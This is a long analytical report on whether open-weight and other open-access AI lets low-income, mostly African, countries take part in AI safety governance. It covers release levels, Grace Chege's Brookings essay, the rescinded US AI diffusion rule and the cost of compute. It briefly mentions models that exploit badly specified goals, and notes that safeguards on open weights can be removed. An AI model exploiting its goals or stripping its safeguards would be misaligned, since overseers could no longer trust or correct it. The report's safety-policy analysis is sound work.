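# Open-access AI and the participation of low-income countries in AI safety governance

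## What open access provides and what taking part in governance requires

Open-access AI is a loose term for arrangements that let people outside the organisation that built an AI model use or study it. These arrangements range from a paid account on the developer's website to a file that anyone can download, and an essay from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, counts all of them as open access. AI safety governance means making decisions about the dangers of such models, such as which tests a model must pass, who may have it, and what happens when it does harm. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and no low-income country builds any. Many people hope that open access partly makes up for this, since a laboratory in Kampala could then examine the same model as one in London.

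That hope combines two separate questions: what a given form of access lets an outsider do with a model, and who decides what happens to the model and its successors.

### From closed models to open source

The most important thing a developer can release or withhold is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's help. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release concerns the timing of access more than its depth. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while studying the possible harms. The table omits staged release and adds supervised access, in which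 a provider gives approved users deeper access on conditions it sets.

| Arrangement | Query the model | Inspect the weights | Fine-tune (train further) | Keep using it if the owner objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No |
| Hosted on the owner's website or app | Yes | No | No | No |
| API access | Yes, by program and in bulk | No | Only if the owner offers it | No |
| Supervised access | Yes | Sometimes, on the provider's terms | Sometimes, on the provider's terms | No |
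| Open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes in practice, though a licence may forbid it |
| Open source | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with code and information on the training data | Yes | Yes, and the licence permits it |

Users of a hosted model can do little more than type something in and read what comes out. An API, which lets outsiders' software send queries to the owner's computers, allows systematic testing and sometimes more than the owner planned. For example, EleutherAI, a research collective, used its evaluation software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. But the owner can watch what each user does, slow the user down or close the account. The same is true of supervised access, often called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting the developer enforce its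 policies, monitor use and revoke permission.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can copy it, alter it, run it on their own machines and pass it on, and the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They can also do research that is impossible through a query interface. For example, interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, sometimes needs the parameters, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The same document notes that reproducing the training from start to finish also requires the data and the training code.

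*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people commonly use "open source" both for models whose weights anyone may download and for models released with everything, including training data. A narrower sense is more useful here. In that sense, a model is open source only if its developer also gives others enough code, information about the data and legal freedom to study, change and share it. Most AI that people call open doesn't meet this standard and is open-weight.

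Developers have also tried giving weights only to selected people, but this depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Meta restricted its LLaMA model to academics and others it approved case by case, and the weights leaked within about a week. Restrictions on API access can be more reliable because the model never leaves the owner's computers.

### The argument for publishing weights

There is a good case that open weights can give poor countries a way into AI safety work, and it starts with cost. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No research budget in a low-income country comes near that. Published weights let people who could never have trained such a model start from a finished one, and the report calls them "critical for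 enabling global majority participation in AI development" ("global majority" is a loose name for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia).

Not needing the developer's permission is the next advantage of open weights, and probably the stronger one. A researcher who works through an API needs the developer to open an account, keep it open and leave the model unchanged until the experiment is over. A researcher with the weights can test the developer's claims about the model and publish an unwelcome answer without losing access, and a colleague elsewhere can repeat the test on an identical copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists these benefits: audits that compare a developer's claims with a model's behaviour, and a pool of evaluators that includes regulators and civil society. A ministry can also run the model on its own machines and so keep health or tax records off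 foreign servers. Nobody can recall the weights once they are downloaded, so users keep the model even if policy changes in California or Beijing.

The downloadable models are also capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated that they lag the best closed models by six months to a year, a figure cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure.

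The properties that help the researcher also help people who want to misuse a model. The Singapore document warns that users can trivially switch off external safeguards such as content filters, and can train a model further for harmful ends. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies already in circulation. The dispute over how much weight that risk deserves is about release policy. Two other limits affect poor countries more directly.

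The first limit is that a released model may still be inaccessible. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and whether the model is useful for the task. A model file too large for any computer in a country is released but not accessible there. The second limit is that the Safety Report's claim concerns only participation in AI *development*. Someone can adapt a model, and even find its faults, without having any say in whether the developer should have released it.

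### Who makes the decisions

Developers make most decisions about access to AI models. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that release practice depended largely on the organisations that built the systems, and that no standards body existed to settle what responsible release meant. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* observes that her release gradient and the best-known proposals for staged and structured access describe choices a developer makes about its own interface. Publishing the weights is one of these choices. A developer that does so permanently gives up control over that version, but still decides alone whether to publish the next one. Solaiman's survey found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially among the more powerful models from large companies.

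The governments that host the developers come next, because they can legislate, demand tests or restrict exports. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the United States and the European Union as the leaders in shaping AI regulation. EU rules also spread to countries that had no part in writing them, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Any government can regulate AI on its own territory, but whether a developer changes its product in response depends a good deal on the size of the market, and low-income countries have small markets.

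Other bodies work mostly through these two. AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and developers or governments may act on their findings. Standards bodies write technical specifications, which bind firms once a law or a contract refers to them. International forums produce principles and declarations that states can carry out or ignore. Membership is uneven here as well. Okolo and Raji note that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have gained influence without the participation of most Global Majority countries.

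### Access and power

Companies often describe releasing a model as "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the phrase.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools available to more people, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet connections. Democratising *development* means helping more people to build and shape AI systems, or to evaluate them from outside. Published models help with this, as do computing grants, training and coordination. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with French government funding and a company to organise the work. Democratising *profits* means sharing them more widely through taxation, philanthropy or a scheme such as the Windfall Clause, under which a firm promises to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed,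 for example, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about whether and how people use, develop and share AI, and who does so.

The four can conflict. If a properly consulted public wanted tight restrictions on some kind of model, democratic governance would require less access. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because the other three are worth having only to the extent that the people they affect want them. They suggest that people who mean only "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

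One of their examples shows how easily the meanings are confused. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended the company's release of its image model Stable Diffusion by arguing that no unelected central body should control such powerful technology. He did not address who should make such a decision, which in this case his own unelected company had made. The release gave wide access to the model but did not change who governed it.

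Influence over decisions also comes in degrees, and for these the standard reference is much older than AI. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, studied American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, one of which she had served as chief adviser on citizen participation. She set out eight rungs:

1. manipulation
2. therapy
3. informing
4. consultation
5. placation
6. partnership
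7. delegated power
8. citizen control

On rungs 1 and 2 of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, officials only pretend to involve people. She called rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, because citizens receive information, give opinions or sit on a committee as advisers while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain power at rung 6, partnership, where they can negotiate. On the top two rungs they hold most of the seats or have full control.

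At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked several hundred residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and offered the vote as proof of participation. The residents had not helped write the plan. Consultation can still influence decisions, as in a case Arnstein describes from Denver. Planners there had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no power to compel this change, but they had information that the planners lacked.

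Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and thought the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder describes city politics, and it applies imperfectly to relations between states. A government may hold a seat in a forum while its country's researchers have no voice there, or the reverse.

### Four steps

Combining Seger's distinction between access and governance with Arnstein's distinction between voice and power gives a short scale for the cases below. The scale is this report's own, not Seger's or Arnstein's.

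1. Use: people in the country can run or query the model for their own purposes.
2. Research: they produce evidence about its safety that others can check.
3. Hearing: a body with a part in the decision receives that evidence and considers it.
4. Decision: they can change the outcome even when the developer or its host government would prefer otherwise.

Use corresponds to the first of Seger's meanings, and research to the part of development that concerns outside evaluation. Governance is divided into hearing and decision, along the line Arnstein drew between tokenism and power. Profits are important but are left out because a country can receive money from AI without having any say over it. The steps need not come in order. For example, a diplomat may vote on a text about models that nobody in her country has tested.

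Suppose a university team in Uganda downloads an open-weight model and gets it to run, which is use. The team translates 300 dangerous requests into Luganda and finds that the model refuses far fewer of them than it does in English. It publishes the prompts and results, and a group in another country reproduces the results on its own copy. This is research, and open weights made it much easier. If the developer's safety staff study the paper, or a testing institute adds Luganda to its tests, the team has reached a hearing. If the developer then repairs the fault in its next model, the team has had real influence, of the Denver kind, but the case still stops at hearing because the developer could have ignored the paper. It would reach the last step if a Ugandan regulator, or a body in which Uganda had an effective vote, could have delayed the release until the fault was repaired.

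The team has full control over its own copy of the model. It can fine-tune that copy to refuse harmful requests in Luganda and offer the safer version to local hospitals. This is a valuable decision about deployment in Uganda, but it has no effect on the copies that other people run.

### Which countries are low-income

The World Bank classifies economies every July by gross national income per person. For the year from July 2026, low-income countries are those with $1,175 or less per person in 2025, and lower-middle-income countries are those with more than that, up to $4,635, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). A copy of the bank's list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), shows 25 low-income economies, including Ethiopia, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. All but four of the 25 are in Africa. The low-income group has fallen from 30% of all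 economies in 1987 to 11% now, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). A country can change groups without any change in people's lives. Togo left the low-income group this year chiefly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person.

Most of the evidence on AI in poor countries comes from lower-middle-income countries rather than low-income ones. Kenya, India and Nigeria, all lower-middle-income, supply many of the researchers, companies and officials in the literature. Of the 13 African countries that Okolo and Raji name as having an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, only Ethiopia and Rwanda are on the current low-income list. A finding from Nairobi or Bangalore may well hold in Niger or Malawi, but if it concerns money, electricity or trained staff, it is probably too optimistic for those countries.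 The cases below therefore give each country's income group.

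## African safety researchers who depend on models shared by others

On 21 February 2025 Brookings published "Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?", an essay by Grace Chege, then a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program, which trains young Africans in AI safety research. Her answer is mostly no, as she concludes that open access "cannot entirely ensure that African countries meaningfully participate in AI safety governance". She had presented the argument two days earlier at a webinar, whose transcript is Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025).

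Chinasa Okolo, who moderated the webinar, co-wrote an earlier version of the argument. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), Alan Chan, Okolo and two colleagues discussed how Western institutions were including more people in AI, for example by hiring workers and opening laboratories and data centres abroad. They argued that redistributing power deserved more attention than inclusion alone. Chege applies a similar test to shared models, a newer form of inclusion.

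### Dependence on the developer

Chege grants that open access helps outsiders do safety research. At the webinar she added that it lets African students and researchers practise on current models, and that regulators who follow the technology closely can write better rules. She worries that all this depends on decisions made outside Africa.

The developer alone decides what to share and with whom, and it can change its mind, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral have done. Chege cites the organisation Open Future, which holds that open approaches flourish when outside incentives produce them. Openness that depends on a company's goodwill lacks such incentives.

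Where people have to apply for access, the developer also judges the applicant. Sienka Dounia, who researches technical AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), told Chege in January 2025 that he meets scepticism when he asks for access to models. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one interview, Dounia was Chege's colleague at ILINA, and the essay omits which developers he asked, what kind of access he wanted, and what reasons they gave. His experience may well be common, but the interview can't show whether African applicants fare worse than other little-known applicants.

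Governments can restrict access too. Chege expects them to share less about advanced models as AI becomes more important to national security. She also thinks African countries' ties with China could make the US government less willing to give them access. China is the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa, and the American export rule discussed below favoured partners whose supply chains did not depend on China. A country could therefore lose access to American models because it had already bought infrastructure from Huawei.

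### Weights already downloaded

The essay counts API access as open access, which makes the dependence look more uniform than it is. Dounia's problem arises when a researcher has to ask for access, which a team that has already downloaded the weights no longer has to do.

If the developer stops publishing, a team that uses open weights keeps its copy but loses access to newer models. This matters because a fault found in a two-year-old model may not exist in the newest one. The team can switch if another developer still publishes a good model. Chege's essay mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the leading closed models at roughly 3% of the running cost. Researchers who use open weights therefore depend little on any single developer, but heavily on at least one capable developer continuing to publish.

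Chege's objection is strongest for research on the most capable closed models. To learn whether such a model will help with a cyberattack, researchers have to test that model, since an older open one is a poor substitute. They still need the developer's permission to do this.

### The American export rule

Chege's main example of government restriction is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of certain models trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations. Officials would normally approve applications for a short list of favoured countries and presume against applications for all others. Chege counts 18 allies on the list, none of them African. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists all 18, including the United States itself.

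The essay omits an important exemption. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that American export law does not cover published technology, so the rule controlled only closed weights, and Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms this. The rule also exempted closed models that had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced open-weight model, so the threshold would rise whenever someone published a larger model.

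People could also retrain a published model and send the result abroad, provided the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence. A team could also have added up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training to an open model, and safety fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

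The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) states that its conditions for approved data centres do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The conditions also allow API access unless the government imposes equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States. An African laboratory could therefore have kept downloading open models and querying closed ones. The rule would probably have stopped developers from giving an African university or ministry the weights of a leading closed model to run on its own servers, though few developers were likely to do that anyway.

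The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but neither came quickly. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which covers a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, notes that the formal repeal had still not happened.

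In late February 2026 the department sent other agencies a draft rule on chips for comment. The rule would have tied licences to the amount of computing power a buyer planned to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Three days later it invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University (2026). By then the US government was trying to sell American AI abroad as well as control who got the chips.

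Chege's example does not show that export controls were cutting African researchers off from open models, because the rule exempted those models. It is better evidence about who makes such decisions. One American administration wrote the rule, including the exemption for published weights, and the next abandoned it within four months. African governments had no vote on either decision.

### Visas, money and an audience

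The other obstacles the essay describes have little to do with the type of access. Chege names shortages of chips, electricity and internet connections, as well as visas, travel costs and a lack of funding for safety research.

Visa refusals and travel costs can keep African researchers out of the international networks in which safety researchers exchange results. Chege's source for this is a 2019 magazine article about AI research in Africa generally, so it is limited evidence about safety researchers in particular. The claim is still plausible, because anyone can put a paper online, but a developer's safety staff are more likely to read it if they have met the author at a workshop or know someone who has. A visa refusal therefore mostly hurts researchers at the third of the four steps, the hearing, and open weights don't help with that step.

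Chege reports that safety made up only 2% of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022. In Africa, she writes, AI funding seems to go mainly to projects in health care, agriculture and education, and national and continental policies suggest that this will continue. Governments with urgent needs in those fields have good reasons for this choice, but it can leave a researcher with a free model and no funding to test it for six months.

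### Chege's remedies

Since development projects have the money, Chege suggests that researchers present safety as something those projects need. For example, they could tell the makers of an educational tool that a model prone to disinformation would harm pupils' learning and the makers' reputation. She adds that further research is needed to find out which arguments persuade funders. I expect this approach to work best for faults that appear inside a project, such as wrong medical advice, and much less well for risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, which people running a school project would not see as their problem.

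Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* observes that African leaders seem to have paid more attention to bias than to other AI risks, and funders may well do the same.

Chege also wants African researchers to form regional networks that share computers, divide large computing jobs between institutions and avoid duplicating work. She points to the European Network for AI Safety and to Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme that funds and connects African AI researchers. AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) suggests that development programmes may take up safety. It covers deepfakes in elections, surveillance, cybercrime and the unreliability of models trained on Western data.

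Chege's most ambitious proposal is to trade expertise for access to models. Developers test their models mostly in English and know little about African conditions, so African teams could specialise in tests that simulate those conditions and offer the results to developers who give them access. Anthropic has used crowd workers to attack its models to find weaknesses, but the results can vary with who the attackers are. Chege thinks an African organisation with standard procedures could do this more consistently. At the webinar she said that such expertise would also strengthen African governments in negotiations, "because they have something to offer".

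Two things could weaken that bargain. First, safety evidence is most useful when others can check it, which normally means publishing it, and a developer can read a published paper without giving anything in return. A team that withholds its results to trade them keeps its leverage but makes the results harder to verify. Second, the arrangement could become contract work, in which African testers supply reports and the developer decides what to do with them. Chan, Okolo and their colleagues criticised a similar kind of inclusion in 2021.

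Finally, Chege suggests that governments negotiate for model access in international agreements, and she calls for global commitments to share the benefits of AI. Unlike her other remedies, an agreement could give a country a claim to access that a company could not cancel at will, provided that the company's own government enforced it. But low-income countries have little to bargain with. At the webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the more modest suggestion that diplomats could press for developing countries to have access to computing power hosted abroad, at least for socially beneficial uses. He also noted that companies have a commercial incentive to sell access to their models.

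### African safety work in 2025 and 2026

ILINA runs a yearly fellowship for junior researchers and a seminar for young Africans, and produces its own research. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, was lead author on *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper addressed to governments. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a newer centre at the University of Cape Town in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country.

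*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed African proposal for safety testing so far. Members of both organisations worked on it, and Dounia is one of its nine authors. It starts from how developers define catastrophe, which for Anthropic and OpenAI means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI system could wreck the entire economy of a country that produces $15 billion a year without reaching the financial threshold. The paper proposes counting a loss of 5% of a country's GDP as critical harm, which would be $750 million in this example.

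The paper then examines how a model could cause harm on that scale in African conditions. It focuses on cases in which AI greatly magnifies an existing danger, too fast for people and governments to cope. For instance, someone could use a model to write large amounts of material inciting ethnic violence, which then spreads by radio and text message where fact-checkers cannot follow it. The paper suggests dividing the work of estimating such risks. Technical experts, some of them abroad, would judge what the model can do. Local specialists in health, infrastructure and government would then judge what would happen next, which they could do without access to the model.

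Ireri and colleagues argue that unfamiliar languages and conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere. They do not claim that Africa has its own kinds of misalignment. A model that learns to exploit a badly specified goal will do so in both Lagos and London. If this argument is right, developers have a selfish reason to pay for African testing, and Chege's proposal to trade expertise for access looks more realistic.

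The paper is a framework and a guide, and it does not report tests of an open-weight model. It recommends free tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and discusses what testing would cost. It gives a minimum price for leading closed models of $10 per million output tokens (words or word fragments), and says that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, 50 million tokens would cost $500, so the larger figure needs further explanation. Even $500 is about five months' average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income group. The paper asks developers to offer African researchers API access, computing grants and mentoring. A year after Dounia's interview, he and his co-authors were still asking for access.

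In September 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance held a webinar on African AI safety with speakers from Research ICT Africa and the company minoHealth AI (Research ICT Africa, *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, 2025). African participants at a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* wanted access to models for evaluation and research, shared computing power and African safety institutes. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, not only a seat at existing meetings.

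These sources agree, but they are less independent than they look. Okolo co-wrote the 2021 paper and the 2026 testing proposal, and moderated the Brookings webinar. Abungu co-wrote the testing proposal and the Brookings essay on regional capacity, and he coordinates the organisation that employed Chege. The British government and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded one author's work on the testing proposal. The research centres are in middle-income countries or have ties to universities in rich ones, so they are weak evidence of what a researcher in Burundi or Malawi could do.

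Evidence that anyone with power has acted on this work is harder to find. In her essay, Chege names no developer that changed a model because of an African safety finding, and Ireri and colleagues present their requests to developers as still to be done. At the webinar, Chege said that ILINA works with African policymakers on regulations that take AI safety into account, but she did not name a rule that had changed as a result. Those policymakers may be the easiest audience to reach. A health ministry that reads a worrying test result can decline to buy the model, even if its developer never sees the paper.

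## The computing power needed to use a downloaded model

To produce a test result like that, a researcher has to run the model. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, but using them requires a computer with enough memory to hold them, which is very expensive for the largest models. How much of an obstacle this is depends on the size of the model and how many hours the work takes.

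### How much memory a model needs

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a computer normally keeps all of them in fast memory while it runs the model. They take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can round each number to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. This gives a simple rule:

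memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB of memory, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, a size some open-weight releases now reach, needs 1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. Six of them hold 480 GB, so the model needs at least seven. Seven leave 60 GB for working memory, which stores intermediate results and grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

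Many of the largest open models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. This saves computation but not memory, because different words use different parameters. A researcher who can tolerate slow output, at a few words a second or fewer, can run such a model from a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory.

Rounding also complicates safety research. A rounded copy can behave differently from the original, so a team that finds a fault at 4 bits should check whether it also appears at the precision the developer published. If that is 16 bits, the trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 GB of memory, or 25 chips.

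### What the chips cost

Most university departments anywhere cannot afford to buy seven chips. *AI for Africa* (2024), a report by GSMA, the trade body of mobile phone operators, put the price of Nvidia's most powerful chips at up to $40,000 each. Seven would cost up to $280,000, not including the server, cooling and any import duty.

Most people rent instead. In May 2026 an H100 cost an average of $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa, according to Sarah Rees of the price-tracking company Signwl, as reported by allAfrica. She attributed the difference to limited supply and expensive energy. Some companies charge much less. Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* advertises the company's own H100s, which are outside Africa, at $2.65 an hour. The table shows prices for the minimum of seven chips and counts a month as 720 hours.

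| Rate per chip | Seven chips for an hour | Seven chips for a month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.65 (Spheron's advertised price) | $19 | $13,400 |
| $7.32 (world average) | $51 | $36,900 |
| $13.55 (African average) | $95 | $68,300 |

At the world average price, running the trillion-parameter model for a month costs as much as 31 people at the top of the World Bank's low-income group earn in a year. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) reports that most African data scientists who pay for cloud computing can afford about $1,000 a month, which is the best available yardstick for a research budget. One month of the model would use up three years of that budget. The figure is for Africa as a whole, so it is probably generous for Burundi or Malawi.

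But a safety test rarely takes a month. The imaginary Ugandan team needs 600 answers, 300 in each of two languages, and seven chips can produce them in well under an hour. If the team allows three hours for copying the weights and fixing mistakes, it pays about $154 at the world average price or $285 at the African average, which a small grant covers. The monthly price matters to a hospital that wants the model available day and night, or to a research group that works on it continuously.

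### Running, testing, fine-tuning and training

Testing a model takes the same memory as running it, and the amount of computing depends on how much text the model produces during the test. A refusal test like the Ugandan one needs little computing. Testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack needs far more, because it requires many long attempts and a network of simulated targets. Interpretability research needs additional computing to record the model's internal values, and researchers usually want to run the model at its original precision.

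Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it if the researcher changes every parameter. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must also store the direction in which to change each one and a record of recent changes. That is 128 GB, or two chips, for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16,000 GB, or 200 chips, for the trillion-parameter model. A popular alternative leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, which takes little more memory than running the model.

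The computing time for training is easy to estimate. Each token in the training text takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter. Suppose a team fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of safe answers in Luganda:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job takes one chip 20 minutes and costs less than $3 at the world average price. Most of the real expense comes from generating the answers.

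Training the same model from scratch might take 15 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 million times as much text. The same calculation then gives half a million chip-hours, or about $3.7 million, for what is now a small model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to an estimate in the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. People who use published weights do not have to pay for this training.

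### What African data scientists have

In a November 2024 guest article for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Tsado and Lee reported how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the largest network of AI talent in Africa, get computing power. Only 1% had AI chips in their own offices, and 4% paid for chips in the cloud. The other 95% worked on laptops without such chips or used the free version of Google Colab, an online service that limits how long and how heavily people can use it.

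These figures are rough. Tsado and Lee give no breakdown by country and do not explain how they measured access. Both also have a stake in the findings, because Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which wants donors to install chips in Africa. The sample covers data scientists in general, few of whom are likely to work on safety.

The 95% can still use open models. Their laptops can run the 8-billion-parameter model, and Colab's free chips have usually had enough memory to fine-tune it by the shortcut method. But they cannot practically run the trillion-parameter model, and limited computing power slows their work. According to Tsado and Lee, a start-up in a rich country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African one may wait up to six days. This delay may hurt a safety researcher more than any single bill, because finding a fault usually takes many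 attempts.

### Two cost figures that need correcting

The Brookings essay on African safety researchers uses the Zindi figures and repeats two prices that do not fit the market.

Tsado and Lee write that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100. That works out at $17 an hour. Later in the same article they write that $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour. The two rates are inconsistent, and both are higher than the 2026 averages for the newer and faster H100.

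The cause may be a confusion between chips and machines. At the time, Amazon rented out A100s in machines of eight, at about $33 an hour per machine. If Tsado and Lee used that price, their $5,000 was the cost of renting eight chips. The World Bank report seems to contain the same mistake. It gives $98 an hour for an Amazon machine "powered by an NVIDIA H100 chip", but Amazon's machine at that price had eight chips, so each cost about $12 an hour.

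With $1,000 a month, someone can rent one H100 for four and a half hours a day at the 2026 world average price, more than twelve hours at Spheron's price, and only two and a half hours at the African average. The original figure is therefore close for someone who must rent within Africa, but much too pessimistic for someone who can rent abroad.

Brookings reports that an A100, a type of GPU, costs 75% of annual GDP per head in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. It took these percentages from a study by the AI4D programme. GSMA also gives AI4D's percentages for Kenya and South Africa, but as the price of "a GPU", without mentioning the A100. Kenya's GDP per head is about $2,000, so 75% of it is $1,500, but a new A100 cost around $10,000 or more.

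GSMA adds that the chip costs 31 times more, as a share of income, in Kenya than in high-income countries. The share in high-income countries must then be about 2.4%, or $1,200 where GDP per head is $50,000, which is the price of a good gaming graphics card. An actual A100 would have cost about five years of Kenyan GDP per head. The essay therefore probably overstates the cost of renting and badly understates the cost of buying.

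### Where the chips are

In 2024 Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins at Oxford counted the countries where large cloud companies rent out computers. According to the summary in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), they found such sites in 39 countries, but sites with AI chips in only 30. China and the United States had 49 of the sites with AI chips, and all other countries together had 52. The researchers call countries with chips good enough for training models the Compute North, those with chips suited only to running models the Compute South, and those with neither the Compute Desert. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites estimates from Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%.

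Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of the capacity of data centres that rent space to outside firms, according to the World Bank.

Distance alone is a small problem for research. A scientist in Kigali can rent chips in London, and a delay of a fraction of a second does not spoil a safety test. The chips' location matters more to a ministry that wants to keep health records in the country, or to anyone who fears that a foreign government could order the cloud company to close accounts. The World Bank also reports that low-income countries bought about 0% of American cloud exports in 2023, which is more worrying. The trade data leave out very small flows, but the figure suggests that hardly anyone in these countries rents chips from the United States either.

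Price is one reason for this, and difficulty making payments is another. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* reports that in Ethiopia, a low-income country, foreign exchange restrictions make it hard to pay for cloud services, and high import taxes raise the price of hardware. An Ethiopian researcher with a grant in birr may therefore be unable to spend it on an American server. AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024) lists getting local payment systems accepted among its priorities, alongside donated hardware and cloud credits. Accepting local payments would cost cloud companies much less than building a new data centre.

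### Electricity and internet connections

About 605 million Africans, or 44%, have no electricity, according to ONE Campaign's *AI risks making global inequality worse*. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, according to the Brookings essay, and fewer than 13% of people in Burundi, South Sudan and the Central African Republic used the internet in early 2024. In surveys across the continent reported in Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), four in ten people said they never use the internet.

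Those numbers describe whole populations. University researchers are usually better connected, but they still have to plan around the model's size. At a steady 10 megabits a second, the 4 GB model downloads in under an hour and the 500 GB model in four and a half days. A researcher who rents chips abroad avoids the long download, because the weights go straight to the data centre and only text crosses her own connection. The small model can also keep running on a laptop's battery when the power fails.

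The Science for Africa Foundation (2026) scored research institutions' readiness for AI-intensive science at 40.1% on average. It received 118 submissions from 28 countries and used the 67 that passed a quality check. The institutions chose to take part, so the true average may be lower. The foundation concluded that scarce hardware was only part of the problem, since institutions also lacked storage, software, reliable energy, workable purchasing rules and trained staff. A donated server can go unused if any of these is missing.

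### What falling prices change

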